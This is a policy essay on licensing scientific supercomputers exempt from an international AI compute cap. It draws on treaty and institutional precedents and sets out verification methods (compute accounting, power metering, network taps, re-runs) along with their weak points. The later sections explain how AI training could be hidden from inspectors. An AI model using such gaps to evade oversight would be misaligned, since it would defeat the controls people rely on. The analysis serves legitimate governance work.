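The Chemical Weapons Convention, which is in force, has a much tighter exemption. It bans chemical weapons but lets states make small amounts of the most dangerous agents, listed in Schedule 1, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection (such as testing gas masks). Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It must make them at a "single small-scale facility",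 with some smaller exceptions.

| Where a state may make Schedule 1 chemicals | Purpose | Limit | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | Reaction vessels of at most 100 litres each; 500 litres in total, ignoring vessels of 5 litres or less | Yes |
| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
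| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Under 100 g a year each | No |

The state must describe a new facility in detail, including an inventory of its equipment, at least 180 days before it opens, and must agree the inspection procedures before work begins. It must give the same notice of any planned change. Every year it declares what the facility made and what it expects to make next. Inspectors visit the facility and leave monitoring instruments in place. The production lines may not be set up for continuous operation, so the facility has to work in batches.

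These rules limit the purpose, stock, yearly supply, equipment and number of sites, and the limits reinforce one another. Even if every vessel were full of pure product, at roughly a kilogram per litre, one batch would yield about half a tonne. A state that wanted 100 tonnes would have to run the plant about 200 times under inspection.

An exempt computing centre could have similar limits: one site per state or group of states, a maximum number of H100-equivalents, a maximum length for each job and a yearly total. But the chemical limits are safe mainly because they are so low. The one-tonne limit is very small compared with the chemical weapons stockpiles that states declared, which ran to tens of thousands of tonnes. A centre large enough to be useful for climate science has no comparable margin, because it could exceed MIRI's training limit in a day or two.

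The centre therefore needs a separate and much lower cap on AI training. Suppose a centre with 10,000 H100s were allowed 10^24 FLOP of training a year, about 0.3 percent of the machine's capacity. If 75 projects shared this equally, each would get about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Even if all 75 teams secretly pooled their shares, they could train only one model a year at the level the MIRI draft already treats as its limit. The cap would still be less secure than the chemical one, which is physically enforced because a small vessel cannot hold a large batch. The machine could train a large model if inspectors mistook the work for simulation.

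### When the approved science is AI training

Some of the science that a licence would permit is AI training. A weather-forecasting network, for example, learns from decades of past weather and can then produce a forecast with far less computing than a simulation needs. Training it could look much like training a chatbot to a monitor that sees only network traffic and power use.

In the United States this kind of work is now national policy. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. The order, as quoted by supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood, plans to "train scientific foundation models and create AI agents to test new hypotheses". A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data, which researchers then adapt to particular tasks. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the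 Genesis Mission* (2026) reports 278 selected projects and contributions from more than 15 federal agencies. Department of Energy supercomputers would train models on hundreds of subtypes of rare cancers, and on the health records and genomes of veterans. The same machines run large simulations, and the Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* notes that the department gives scientists time on its flagship supercomputers for both purposes. Slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) describe the mission's infrastructure as a foundation for large-scale AI training.

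The White House announcement does not give the size of any training run, but two rough calculations indicate the range. A team that trains a weather model on 32 H100s for four weeks, at half their 16-bit peak speed, uses about 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The MIRI draft would permit that run with approval. At the other end is INCITE's award of a million node-hours for foundation models of materials. On Frontier, at a fifth of the rated speed of its accelerators, that much time would produce 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If a team spent such an award on a single run, it would exceed the MIRI limit and need a carve-out. (A real project would probably divide the time among many smaller runs.)

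**A ban on training** at exempt centres is the simplest rule. Researchers could still run finished networks there, and could train models elsewhere on data from the centre's simulations. How much the ban would hinder them depends on how large a machine the cap allows elsewhere. Under a cap of 10,000 H100s, a legal machine could complete the 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP run in less than three days, so the ban would hinder them little. Under a cap of 16 H100s, the weather model would take eight weeks, which a patient team could accept, but the materials model would take more than four years.

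A ban also needs a definition of training. The MIRI draft counts any process that optimises an AI's parameters as training, and Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad. Some scientific programs keep training a small network inside a simulation as it runs. Weather centres also use gradients to fit a simulation's starting conditions to observations. This doesn't train an AI, but inspectors would have to know enough meteorology to recognise that.

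**A FLOP budget for each project** would let small scientific models through. It can be set from the centre's total, as in the example above, where the weather model would need three projects' shares. The budget has to cover failed attempts, trial runs and the final model. Otherwise a team could train for months and declare only the last week. The budget should be much smaller for any project that starts from an existing general-purpose model, because relatively little further training can change what such a model can do. The MIRI draft likewise sets a lower cap for post-training.

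A budget limits how much compute a team uses for training, but not what it trains. A project could use its entire legal allowance to test a new training method for chatbots, and the finding might be more dangerous than the small model trained in the test.

**A list of permitted methods** addresses this gap. Under the MIRI draft, any training run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, and inspectors check the code against it. The list covers methods such as network design, training algorithms, data preparation and ways of dividing work among chips. If developers cannot introduce better methods, a given number of FLOP should keep producing AIs of roughly the same ability. An unlisted technique would also be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

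A list of techniques cannot show whether a project is scientific, because the same kind of network can be trained on protein sequences for a cancer model or on English text for a chatbot. The licence would have to restrict the training data and the tasks as well. A list would also slow science down, since a physicist with a better training algorithm would have to wait for the technical body to add it, and the body might refuse because the algorithm worked well for AI in general.

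A ban seems the best of these rules for an exempt centre under a high cap, because researchers can train almost any permitted model on a legal machine. Under a cap as low as 16 H100s, a ban would stop useful research, so it is better to combine a yearly total for the centre, a budget for each project, and approved methods and data for the larger runs. The United States may refuse either arrangement for machines it has just assigned to the Genesis Mission. It would give up much less if the exempt centre were an additional machine.

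Some applications would be a problem even if they involved no AI training. One Genesis challenge is to develop more efficient chips, including chips for AI. The MIRI draft restricts research into more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them, so a simulation of new transistor materials could break the agreement while looking like ordinary materials science. Other challenges concern the design of nuclear weapon components. Reviewers would need to examine a project's purpose as well as its computing, and states would have to decide whether military research qualifies at all. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits protective work, but outside the main facility it allows only one site for it, which may produce at most 10 kg of restricted chemicals a year.

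### Whether exemptions spread

Once climate scientists have an exemption, other groups will ask for one. The MIRI draft already names automotive and medical products as candidates, and those industries can lobby harder than climatologists. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, has had several kinds of exemption for decades, so it is a useful test of this worry.

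Essential-use exemptions under the Montreal Protocol fell from 14,281 tonnes in 1996, nearly all of it chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), to 682 tonnes in 2009 and 65 in 2018, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions*. The total rose in some years, though. It went up slightly in 2002 and again in 2004, when it reached 7,720 tonnes, and it jumped from 682 tonnes in 2009 to 2,488 in 2010. Developing countries had to stop using CFCs in 2010, so some of them probably needed exemptions for the first time. Exemptions under a compute agreement could jump in the same way whenever new states joined or the cap became stricter.

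The procedure helped keep the totals down. The treaty's members approved a specific quantity for each year, so an exemption did not continue by default. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Exemptions from the Class I Phaseout* describes how this worked for methyl bromide, a pesticide with a separate "critical-use" exemption. Users requested amounts, the members approved them, and the agency then allocated that year's production. By 2025 only one country still had such an exemption, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

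The exemption for laboratories is closer to a licence for science, and its record is mixed. It covers a whole category of small uses, so individual laboratories do not have to justify each purchase. The treaty's members have removed some uses over time. According to FindLaw, tests for oil in water, tests for tar in road materials and forensic fingerprinting lost their exemption from January 2002. But the members have also added uses, including certain laboratory uses of methyl bromide listed by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. In the United States, the whole exemption was due to expire at the end of 2021, but the Environmental Protection Agency's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2021) extended it indefinitely, in line with a decision by the members.

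A permanent exemption does little harm if the quantities are tiny, but exempting larger quantities can be harmful. The treaty exempts feedstocks, which are ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other products. Negotiators wrongly assumed that these chemicals posed an insignificant threat to the environment.

The Montreal Protocol shows that exemptions can shrink, but this was easier for CFCs than it would be for computing. Most of the essential-use CFCs went into asthma inhalers, and manufacturers developed inhalers that worked without them. Climate scientists will probably keep wanting faster computers, because a finer model grid always needs more computing. Under the AI Diffusion Framework, the allowance for a company approved in one country was set from the outset to rise eightfold in about two years.

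States will probably face pressure to increase an exempt centre's allowance at every renewal. They could still copy the procedure that worked for CFCs by approving a fixed quantity each year, publishing the total and removing uses that no longer need an exemption. For example, if better software let the 1.25 km climate model run at a useful speed on a legal machine, the next licence would exclude the model and the centre's total would fall by 37 million chip-hours.

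## Who would own and run a shared international centre

If one state holds the licence alone, it also controls the building that houses the supercomputer. Joint ownership would give other governments access to the building. The owners would have to agree on who pays, who votes, who employs the staff and whose scientists get the computing time. European states have settled these questions twice, at CERN for particle accelerators and at EuroHPC for supercomputers.

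### CERN

CERN lies on the border between Switzerland and France and has 25 member states. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits it to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and work closely related to it. CERN may not do military work and must publish its results or otherwise make them available. A duty to publish would be useful at an exempt computing centre, because a team that had used 37 million chip-hours would have to produce simulations to account for them.

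A Council of member states governs CERN. Each state sends up to two delegates and has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, but budgets and the choice of Director-General need two-thirds, and admitting a new member needs unanimity. States pay in proportion to their national income, averaged over three years, so Germany pays far more than Bulgaria for the same vote. The Council can cap any one state's share. A state that falls about two years behind on its payments loses its vote. States that join later also pay towards the equipment the others have already built.

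CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government. CERN also signs a separate agreement with each country where it has a laboratory to regulate their "special relations". The founders of an exempt centre could use such an agreement to guarantee inspectors entry to the site, but it would not be enough to protect the centre from seizure.

A centre modelled on CERN would have to drop the clause that lets members refuse to share any information if they think sharing it would harm their own security. The clause does little damage in particle physics, but at an exempt centre a government could use it to withhold what the other owners most wanted to know, such as why one of its institutes needed 10,000 chips for a month.

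CERN's break with Russia shows that a collapse in relations between states can end a country's cooperation with a shared laboratory. Russia, which was never a member, had observer status and a cooperation agreement that renewed every five years unless one side gave six months' notice. The CERN Council suspended the observer status in March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. Exchanges of money, materials and staff also stopped, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*. In December 2023, CERN (2023) announced that it would let the agreement lapse, and cooperation ended on 30 November 2024.

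Before Russia invaded Ukraine, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). About 90 people found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave, but had a year's access to CERN's data to finish their theses. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and promised equipment worth 50 million francs.

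Several hundred of the 1,000 belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research near Moscow, which has its own agreement with CERN and could continue its existing projects. Critics wanted CERN to end that agreement as well, partly because Russia supplied nearly 80 percent of the institute's budget and 93 percent of its employees, even though the institute has 16 member countries. Having many members therefore does not prove that they share control.

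CERN could carry on without Russia. Expelling an owner from an exempt centre would be harder, because the expelled state would lose its ability to inspect the machine as well as its computing time. It might then suspect the remaining owners of training a prohibited AI, and it would have one less reason to respect the cap. The founding treaty should therefore let the owners suspend a state's researchers but allow its inspectors to stay for as long as the state remains in the wider agreement.

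### EuroHPC

EuroHPC comes closer to a shared computing centre because it already buys and owns supercomputers. It is a "joint undertaking", a public body that the European Union sets up with partners for a particular purpose. The Union established it in 2018 and re-established it in 2021. The 2021 regulation lists 29 participating states, including Norway and Iceland, alongside the Union itself.

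A "hosting entity", typically an established national computing centre, operates each EuroHPC supercomputer. EuroHPC invites bids to host a new machine, and its Governing Board chooses the winner. EuroHPC then signs a hosting agreement with the winner and leads the purchase. EuroHPC owns the largest class of machine outright. The Union pays up to half the cost of buying and running it, and the host country, or a consortium of countries, pays the rest. For machines in the class below, the Union's share is at most 35 percent and ownership is joint. A country that already hosts a machine in either class must wait at least five years before it can bid for a new one.

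LUMI, in Kajaani, Finland, follows a consortium model of this kind that predates the 2021 regulation. CSC, the Finnish computing centre that hosts it, puts its total budget at over €202 million, half from the EU and half from the consortium. According to LUMI, the consortium has eleven member countries, from Iceland to Switzerland. The machine has nearly 3,000 accelerator nodes with the same AMD chips as Frontier, equivalent to about 4,600 H100s.

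JUPITER, at Jülich, has a single host country, Germany. EuroHPC JU owns the machine and funded half of it, while a German federal ministry and a ministry of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia each paid a quarter (EuroHPC JU, 2025). ITPro's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer, Jupiter, is now live* gives the cost as €500 million and the size as 24,000 superchips. Lockwood notes that €273 million of that sum went on hardware, software and services.

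| Machine | Cost | Who pays | Size or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI, Finland | Over €202 million | Half EU, half consortium countries | About 4,600 H100-equivalents |
| JUPITER, Germany | €500 million | Half EU, half Germany | About 24,000 H100-equivalents |
| LUMI-AI, Finland | €387.8 million | EuroHPC and six countries | Due in 2027 |
| AI gigafactory, up to seven planned | About €4 billion each on average | Mostly private companies | At least 75,000 accelerators |

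CERN's members pooled their money because few could have afforded its accelerators alone. JUPITER cost much less, and a single German state contributed €125 million. The United States and China can easily afford such machines alone, so they would share one only if the compute agreement allowed them no other way to exceed the cap.

The Union's share of **access time** on a machine is proportional to its share of the cost, and the host country or consortium gets the rest. Users apply for the Union's share through open calls, and peer reviewers assess their projects. Public-sector researchers pay nothing but must share their results openly. Commercial users pay market prices and may use no more than 20 percent of the Union's time.

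The eleven consortium countries have more freedom with their half of LUMI. LUMI's *Resource allocation* explains that each country's share depends on what it paid, and that each distributes its share under its own policies, as an extension of its national computers. If an exempt centre worked this way, a government could approve an unsuitable project and run it in its own share of the time, so all projects would have to go through one common review.

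Researchers in the EU, or in countries associated with its research programmes, can apply for the Union's share of computing time. People elsewhere get time only if the Governing Board finds their case justified, "taking into account the interests of the Union". The machines are mainly for civilian work, but the Union can demand direct access for purposes it considers essential to its security and defence. CERN's convention has no such exception. A rival state would not be much reassured by a shared computer that its neighbours could lawfully use for defence at short notice.

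The Union holds half the votes on the Governing Board and casts them as a single block, so nothing passes without it. The states split the other half equally on administrative matters. For tenders and transfers of ownership, only the states that paid for the machine concerned vote, in proportion to their contributions, and a decision needs 75 percent of the total vote. Germany paid all of the states' half of the cost of JUPITER, so Germany and the Union can each veto such decisions about it.

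The regulation allows EuroHPC to transfer one of its largest machines to the hosting entity five years after the acceptance tests, in return for its remaining value. This is a sensible way to dispose of an ageing supercomputer, but at an exempt centre it would turn a shared machine into a national one that could still train a prohibited AI. The treaty would have to require the owners to dismantle old hardware or divide it into clusters of legal size.

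### How EuroHPC moved into AI

The 2021 regulation covered supercomputing and quantum computing. A 2024 amendment added AI factories, which combine supercomputers suited to AI with support staff for companies and researchers. One example is LUMI-AI, whose builders signed a contract in August 2026. EuroHPC JU (2026) expects it to be available in 2027, mainly for start-ups and small companies but also for other researchers.

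A further amendment, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), came into force on 20 January 2026 and added AI gigafactories, which are meant to develop and run very large AI models. The European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe's AI and quantum capabilities* (2026) presents them as infrastructure for training state-of-the-art models. The Union will cover up to 17 percent of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, participating states must at least match this, and a consortium that may include private companies pays the rest. The Union can either own part of the hardware or buy computing time in advance.

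EuroHPC started looking for AI gigafactory consortia in July 2026. It plans up to seven sites. It expects more than €20 billion of private investment, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The headline investment is €30 billion, but Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) counts only about €1 billion of that as a firm EU commitment. Four sites would have at least 75,000 advanced accelerators each, and three would have at least 100,000 each. Bidding for one part of the tender closed on 3 December 2026, and bids for the other are due by 4 February 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

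Even the smallest of these sites would have more than seven times as many chips as *A Narrow Path* would allow in one cluster, and newer chips are faster than the H100. States set up EuroHPC to share supercomputers, but within eight years it began to sponsor facilities for training frontier AI, and it needed no new treaty to do so. This was not improper, since no cap exists and EuroHPC's members want more AI. CERN's convention changes only when every member state accepts the amendment in writing. An exempt centre would need a rule at least that strict for any change of purpose.

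The gigafactory rules have one feature worth copying. Each site must have a public governance body, separate from the management, with representatives of the Commission and the states that funded the site. The operator needs this body's prior approval for a change of ultimate control, a significant change in the site's strategic purpose, or an access agreement with foreigners that might raise security concerns. The body is meant to protect the Union against outsiders, but the owners of an exempt centre could use a similar one to protect themselves against each other.

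### What rival owners would have to add

Neither institution has to convince suspicious governments that nobody is misusing its machines. A particle accelerator is of little use for anything its members fear, and few Europeans worry that Finland will misuse LUMI. Every January, EuroHPC's hosting entities send the Governing Board an audit report and data on access time. An auditor can use these to confirm how many chip-hours a project used, but not whether it was simulating clouds or training a chatbot. EuroHPC disputes go to the EU's Court of Justice, which China or the United States would presumably not accept as neutral.

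The rival states would need seats on the board, and neither voting system suits them. If the United States and China were among the 25 members of a centre with CERN's rules, 17 smaller states could outvote both of them on the budget. Under EuroHPC's rules, one party would permanently hold half the votes. The two powers would probably insist on vetoes, as in the MIRI draft, but a veto over every project would let either one deny computing time to the other's scientists.

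A compromise is to use a different voting rule for each type of decision. Enlarging the machine or changing its purpose would need every owner's consent. A scientific committee would choose ordinary projects by majority, within limits fixed in the licence. Any one owner could halt a suspicious job for, say, three days while inspectors looked into it. Owners could abuse this power, and ten halts would stretch a 75-day simulation to 105 days, so each owner's halts would need a yearly limit.

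Staff from rival states would have to work side by side, and no single nationality should be able to run the machine alone. This would be hardest to ensure with the host country, because most electricians, guards and technicians live nearby. The centre would need both international staff and inspectors. The staff would run the machine and should follow CERN's rule of taking no instructions from governments. The rival governments would nominate inspectors they trust, because a government that fears cheating also wants somebody in the building who will report back to it, and an official loyal only to the institution may not do that.

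Inspectors should not depend on the operator for their jobs, their budget or their information. The Director-General of a scientific centre wants it to be busy and productive, and would come under pressure to approve jobs quickly. An outside body, such as the Coalition Technical Body in the MIRI draft, should appoint the inspectors and pay them from separate funds. The inspectors would also need authority to stop a job without asking management first.

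### Sharing the computing time

Most states could not build their own exempt centre, and they are more likely to accept a cap if they can use a shared centre. EuroHPC's consortia give small countries access to shared supercomputers. Norway is contributing €20.4 million to LUMI-AI, and Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) reports that Norway's share alone should provide more computing power than all of Olivia, the country's most powerful supercomputer.

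However, dividing time by contribution works badly for the very large jobs that justify an exemption. A machine with JUPITER's 24,000 superchips can supply about 210 million chip-hours a year. A country with a 1 percent stake would get 2.1 million a year, so it would have to save its share for almost 18 years to run the 30-year climate simulation that needs 37 million. If the owners pool the time and award it by merit, the same country's scientists could win all 37 million in one round.

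Allocating time on merit alone would probably favour countries that already have large machines, because their scientists have more experience using them. EuroHPC's board monitors how much of the Union's time goes to each state, and it can fund training for users who lack the skills to compete. An exempt centre could go further and reserve part of its time for projects led from states without a large machine. A reserve of 20 percent on a JUPITER-sized computer would provide 42 million chip-hours a year, enough for one simulation of that size and a few small ones.

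States would want a guarantee that they will receive their computing time. In the 1970s, Iran bought an indirect stake of about 10 percent in Eurodif, a uranium-enrichment company based in France, and never received any enriched uranium from it. A state that has paid for a tenth of a computer in another country could similarly be denied its share of computing time. Publishing the allocation and use of time every month would at least make discrimination easy to see, and the licence could require the centre to pause its largest jobs if it withheld a member's time without cause.

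### Whether hostile states can share a laboratory

SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan, is the most encouraging precedent. Its members include Israel, Iran, the Palestinian Authority, Egypt, Pakistan, Turkey and Cyprus, several of which do not recognise one another. It has a synchrotron, a ring in which fast electrons give off intense light and X-rays. Scientists use these to study materials, proteins and archaeological finds. Its founders set it up under the auspices of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, and modelled its governing council on CERN's.

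SESAME has survived serious political and financial difficulties. In 2010, assassins killed two Iranian physicists who had been involved in the project. Iran blamed Israel but remained a member. International sanctions later made it difficult for Iran to pay its contributions. In 2012, Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each promised an extra $5 million towards construction, and the laboratory opened in 2017.

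SESAME shows that enemies can sit on one council, share a budget and let their scientists use the same equipment. But it provides hardly any evidence about inspection, because its members have little to fear from each other's use of the synchrotron. Secretly misusing it for a month would produce some unauthorised X-ray images, while misusing an exempt centre for a month could produce a dangerous AI. Members of an exempt centre would therefore have a much stronger motive to cheat and to suspect each other of cheating.

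ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, has a more relevant membership because its founders include the United States, China and Russia. Russia kept delivering parts for ITER after invading Ukraine, whereas CERN cut its ties with Russia. One likely reason is that Russia was a full member of ITER and supplied components the project needed, but was only an observer at CERN. If rival countries are to remain in an exempt centre during a crisis, they should probably be full members from the start.

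SESAME opened about 20 years after it was first proposed in 1997. EuroHPC took almost three and a half years to get JUPITER from site selection to full speed, even though its member states were friendly and its institutions were already in place. It chose Jülich as the host in June 2022, and the machine reached its target of a billion billion operations per second in November 2025, according to a timeline in Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *FugakuNEXT 11th ApplicationSeminar* (2025). A compute agreement that came into force quickly would have to license some national machines until a shared centre was ready, and their owners might be reluctant to give them up.

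### The objection to the Multinational AGI Consortium

An early proposal for a shared body allowed to exceed the cap was much more ambitious than a science centre. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed giving one international facility a monopoly on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match or exceed people at most valuable work. Everyone else would have to stay below a training limit, for which they suggest 10^24 FLOP. The consortium would first try to build safer versions of existing systems, and would build stronger ones only if it could prove them safe.

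The facility would be among the most secure on Earth. Its computers would be cut off from the internet, its scientists would work in separate compartments, and anyone who broke a confidentiality agreement could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore. They would have all members share the benefits, but they acknowledge that including many countries conflicts with keeping secrets, and would let only a vetted group do the most advanced research.

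One critic of the proposal argued that it does not matter who owns such a facility. Caps exist because nobody knows how to build very powerful AI safely, and an AI that escapes human control is just as dangerous if an international organisation built it. The critic also saw a problem with any exemption, whether the cap is low or high. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, other countries will want to exceed it for important projects of their own. If it is high enough that exceeding it might be dangerous, the consortium should not exceed it either. A rule without exceptions would also be easier to defend in public than one that trusted a favoured group with something too dangerous for everyone else.

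This is a strong argument against the consortium, which would do what the cap forbids. Its promise to stop at the first sign of danger helps only if its scientists recognise the danger in time, and the case for a cap is based on the risk that they might not. Careful owners may make fewer mistakes, but they would be working on the same unsolved problem.

A licence for simulation is different because the licensed activity is safe at any size: a larger climate model is no more likely to escape human control than a smaller one. The danger is that somebody diverts the machine to AI training. Ownership matters here because it affects how many people would have to cooperate in the diversion and how soon a rival government would hear of it, although it doesn't change what the chips can compute. To divert the machine at a shared centre with the safeguards above, the host state would have to deceive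 or remove the other owners' staff and inspectors.

A good part of the objection survives all the same:

- Other countries will still want exemptions of their own. A shared centre weakens their case only if they get a fair amount of time on it.
- The machine remains as capable as before, so joint ownership offers little protection once a host has decided to break the agreement openly and take the building.
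- If a licence allows AI training above the cap for scientific purposes, the objection applies to that training almost in full. A very large model of biology may be dangerous whoever trains it.
- The owners could all agree to use the centre for frontier AI. EuroHPC's members moved in that direction without any deception, because they wanted the technology.

The hardest problem to solve by institutional design is that all the owners could agree to break the rules together. Inspectors from rival states can catch one owner cheating the others, but they would presumably obey if all their governments ordered them to stand aside. Requiring unanimous written consent could not prevent such a decision, but it would slow it and make it public, so states outside the centre could object.

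### Whether computing know-how would leak

Shared facilities also bring more people into contact with sensitive technology. One possible drawback of an international AGI project, according to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, is that more participants would make information harder to protect. The best-known leak of this kind happened at URENCO, a company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up in the early 1970s to enrich uranium. It uses gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that can make fuel for reactors or, with further enrichment, material for bombs.

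Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor of the project in 1972. His employer had him translate German centrifuge documents, and in 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment site in Almelo. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and details of the companies that supplied the parts. He went on to lead Pakistan's enrichment programme, which produced material for nuclear weapons. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction on procedural grounds.

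Pakistan had no stake in URENCO, but joint ownership still contributed to the theft. German designs were in the Netherlands because the partners were pooling their work, and a subcontractor with lax security could then give an employee access to them. Pooling therefore exposed each partner's secrets to poor security at firms in any of the three countries.

Stolen knowledge of computer hardware would be much less useful than stolen centrifuge designs. A state could build centrifuges from drawings and a list of suppliers, although Pakistan still needed years to do it. Even complete drawings of an H100 would not let a state make one without an advanced chip factory, and very few countries have the equipment for that. Staff at an exempt centre would see finished chips every day, but this would not help their governments much, whether they can already buy the chips or export controls stop them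 from buying in quantity.

The centre's staff would learn how to keep 20,000 chips working on one task by spotting failed parts, tuning the network and restarting jobs from saved data. These skills carry over to AI training. But the United States and China already have plenty of engineers with them, and supercomputing centres publish much of what they learn. Countries with no large computers would benefit most, and under a cap they would have no large cluster on which to use the skills. The spread of these skills therefore seems an acceptable risk in return for wider access.

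Theft of a finished AI would be far worse than theft of a centrifuge design, because the thief could use the AI immediately. Copying a model with 100 billion parameters over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes less than three minutes. The Multinational AGI Consortium would have to guard its model files from all its own members for as long as it existed. A centre restricted to simulation would have no frontier models to steal, which is another reason to keep large-scale AI training out of it. It could also publish nearly everything it produced, so it would face much less conflict between admitting members and keeping secrets.

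A shared centre could also limit who learns how its machine works, as URENCO later did with its centrifuges. When URENCO built an enrichment plant in the United States, it supplied the centrifuges as a "black box", so the host country got the enriched uranium but not the technology. Supercomputer users already send in their programs remotely and get back the results, and most of them never see the machine. Only the operators and inspectors need to know how it works inside.

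Those few people would still learn the weak points of the inspections. An administrator who had worked at the centre for five years would know which signs of AI training the inspectors looked for and which they tended to miss, and could take that knowledge home to a government planning to cheat at another site. Replacing staff often would make it harder for them to conspire with one another, but it would also increase the number of people who knew the weak points.

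## Checking that exempt machines run only approved science

An exempt centre is acceptable only if its inspectors can tell a simulation from AI training when both run on the same chips. No single check does this reliably, so the proposed schemes combine several. This section illustrates the checks with the 30-year ICON climate simulation, which would occupy 20,480 superchips for 75 days.

### One job from approval to result

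The climate team first hands over its source code and input data, as its licence requires. Reviewers who know climate models can compare the code with published versions of ICON and focus on what the team has changed. They learn what the program is written to do, but they can't establish everything it might do. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) points out that automatic analysis of code is incomplete at best, and that tools that follow a program as it runs slow it down considerably.

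The centre itself then turns the reviewed code into a runnable program and signs it. Signing relies on a hash, a short number computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. If the machine starts only programs whose hashes are on an approved list, inspectors know that it is running programs built from the code the reviewers read. They still don't know whether the reviewers understood the code, and the same program can behave differently with different inputs. Signing would also annoy scientists who are used to changing their code several times a day, although many centres already supply ready-made versions of popular programs.

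Next comes the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to nodes. Its log records who ran what, on how many nodes and for how long. On ordinary machines the program's name may be no help, because many users leave it as "a.out", the default. With signed programs, the log could record the hash instead. Inspectors can then do what verification researchers call compute accounting:

unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − approved jobs − idle and repair time

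A machine with 24,000 superchips supplies about 17 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. On the assumptions used earlier (8-bit arithmetic at half an H100's peak speed), a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 28 million chip-hours, so nobody could hide it in the machine's usage records. But a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, takes only 281,000, which is 1.6 percent of one month's supply and less than 1 percent of the chip-hours in the climate job. Compute accounting is therefore much better at ruling out frontier training than at enforcing the draft's limit.

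Power meters provide a check on the log that does not depend on the centre's software. If the log lists a group of chips as idle, their power draw should be low. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also describe how inspectors might estimate the amount of computation from the power draw over time:

operations ≈ energy used × operations per unit of energy

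The second factor is hard to determine. It depends on the number format, memory traffic, temperature and clock speed, so several workloads can produce the same energy reading. Conditions also vary during honest work. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that the training speed of its Llama 3 model varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, about as large as the gap inspectors would be looking for.

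Network measurements give some further evidence of what kind of work a cluster is doing, because climate models exchange data mainly between neighbouring blocks, while AI training usually exchanges it across the whole cluster. Some plasma and materials programs are harder to tell apart from AI training because they use Fourier transforms, which need data from every chip. Inspectors could attach a network tap, which copies the traffic between chips. However, proving from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared workload is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

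Inspectors can test the results by re-running parts of the job. ICON computes one simulated day in about 10 minutes on the full 20,480 superchips, or 44 minutes on 2,048, the smallest set that held the model. If the centre had skipped a tenth of the simulated days, inspectors who re-ran 22 days at random, each from its saved starting state, would have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one missing day. The 22 checks would take 16 hours on 2,048 superchips. If three-quarters of the days were missing, four checks would almost certainly reveal it.

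The re-run will not match the original exactly, because chips round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. These differences grow in a weather model, so inspectors would have to compare short stretches and agree a tolerance beforehand. Keeping the full state for every simulated day would take about 190 petabytes of storage, so inspectors would have to choose which days to save while the job was still running, which is less secure than choosing afterwards. A correct result also does not show how many chip-hours the job used, so inspectors would still need the power readings and the accounts.

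Ideally the re-run would take place on a separate cluster that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "a tall order". For ICON, the separate cluster would also need 2,048 superchips, about 128 times the MIRI draft's threshold for a covered cluster. The centre could repeat the 22 days on its own machine in under four hours, but the inspectors would then be relying on the hardware they were meant to check.

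Finally, all transfers out of the centre can go through one monitored gateway, where inspectors confirm that the files contain climate data and agree with the re-run. Since a trained AI model is small enough to hide among climate files, it would be safer to keep the full output on site, let the scientists analyse it there, and release only averages and coarser maps. These measures make it harder to take an AI model out of the centre, but do not stop a host state from using one inside.

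### Inspection under the MIRI draft

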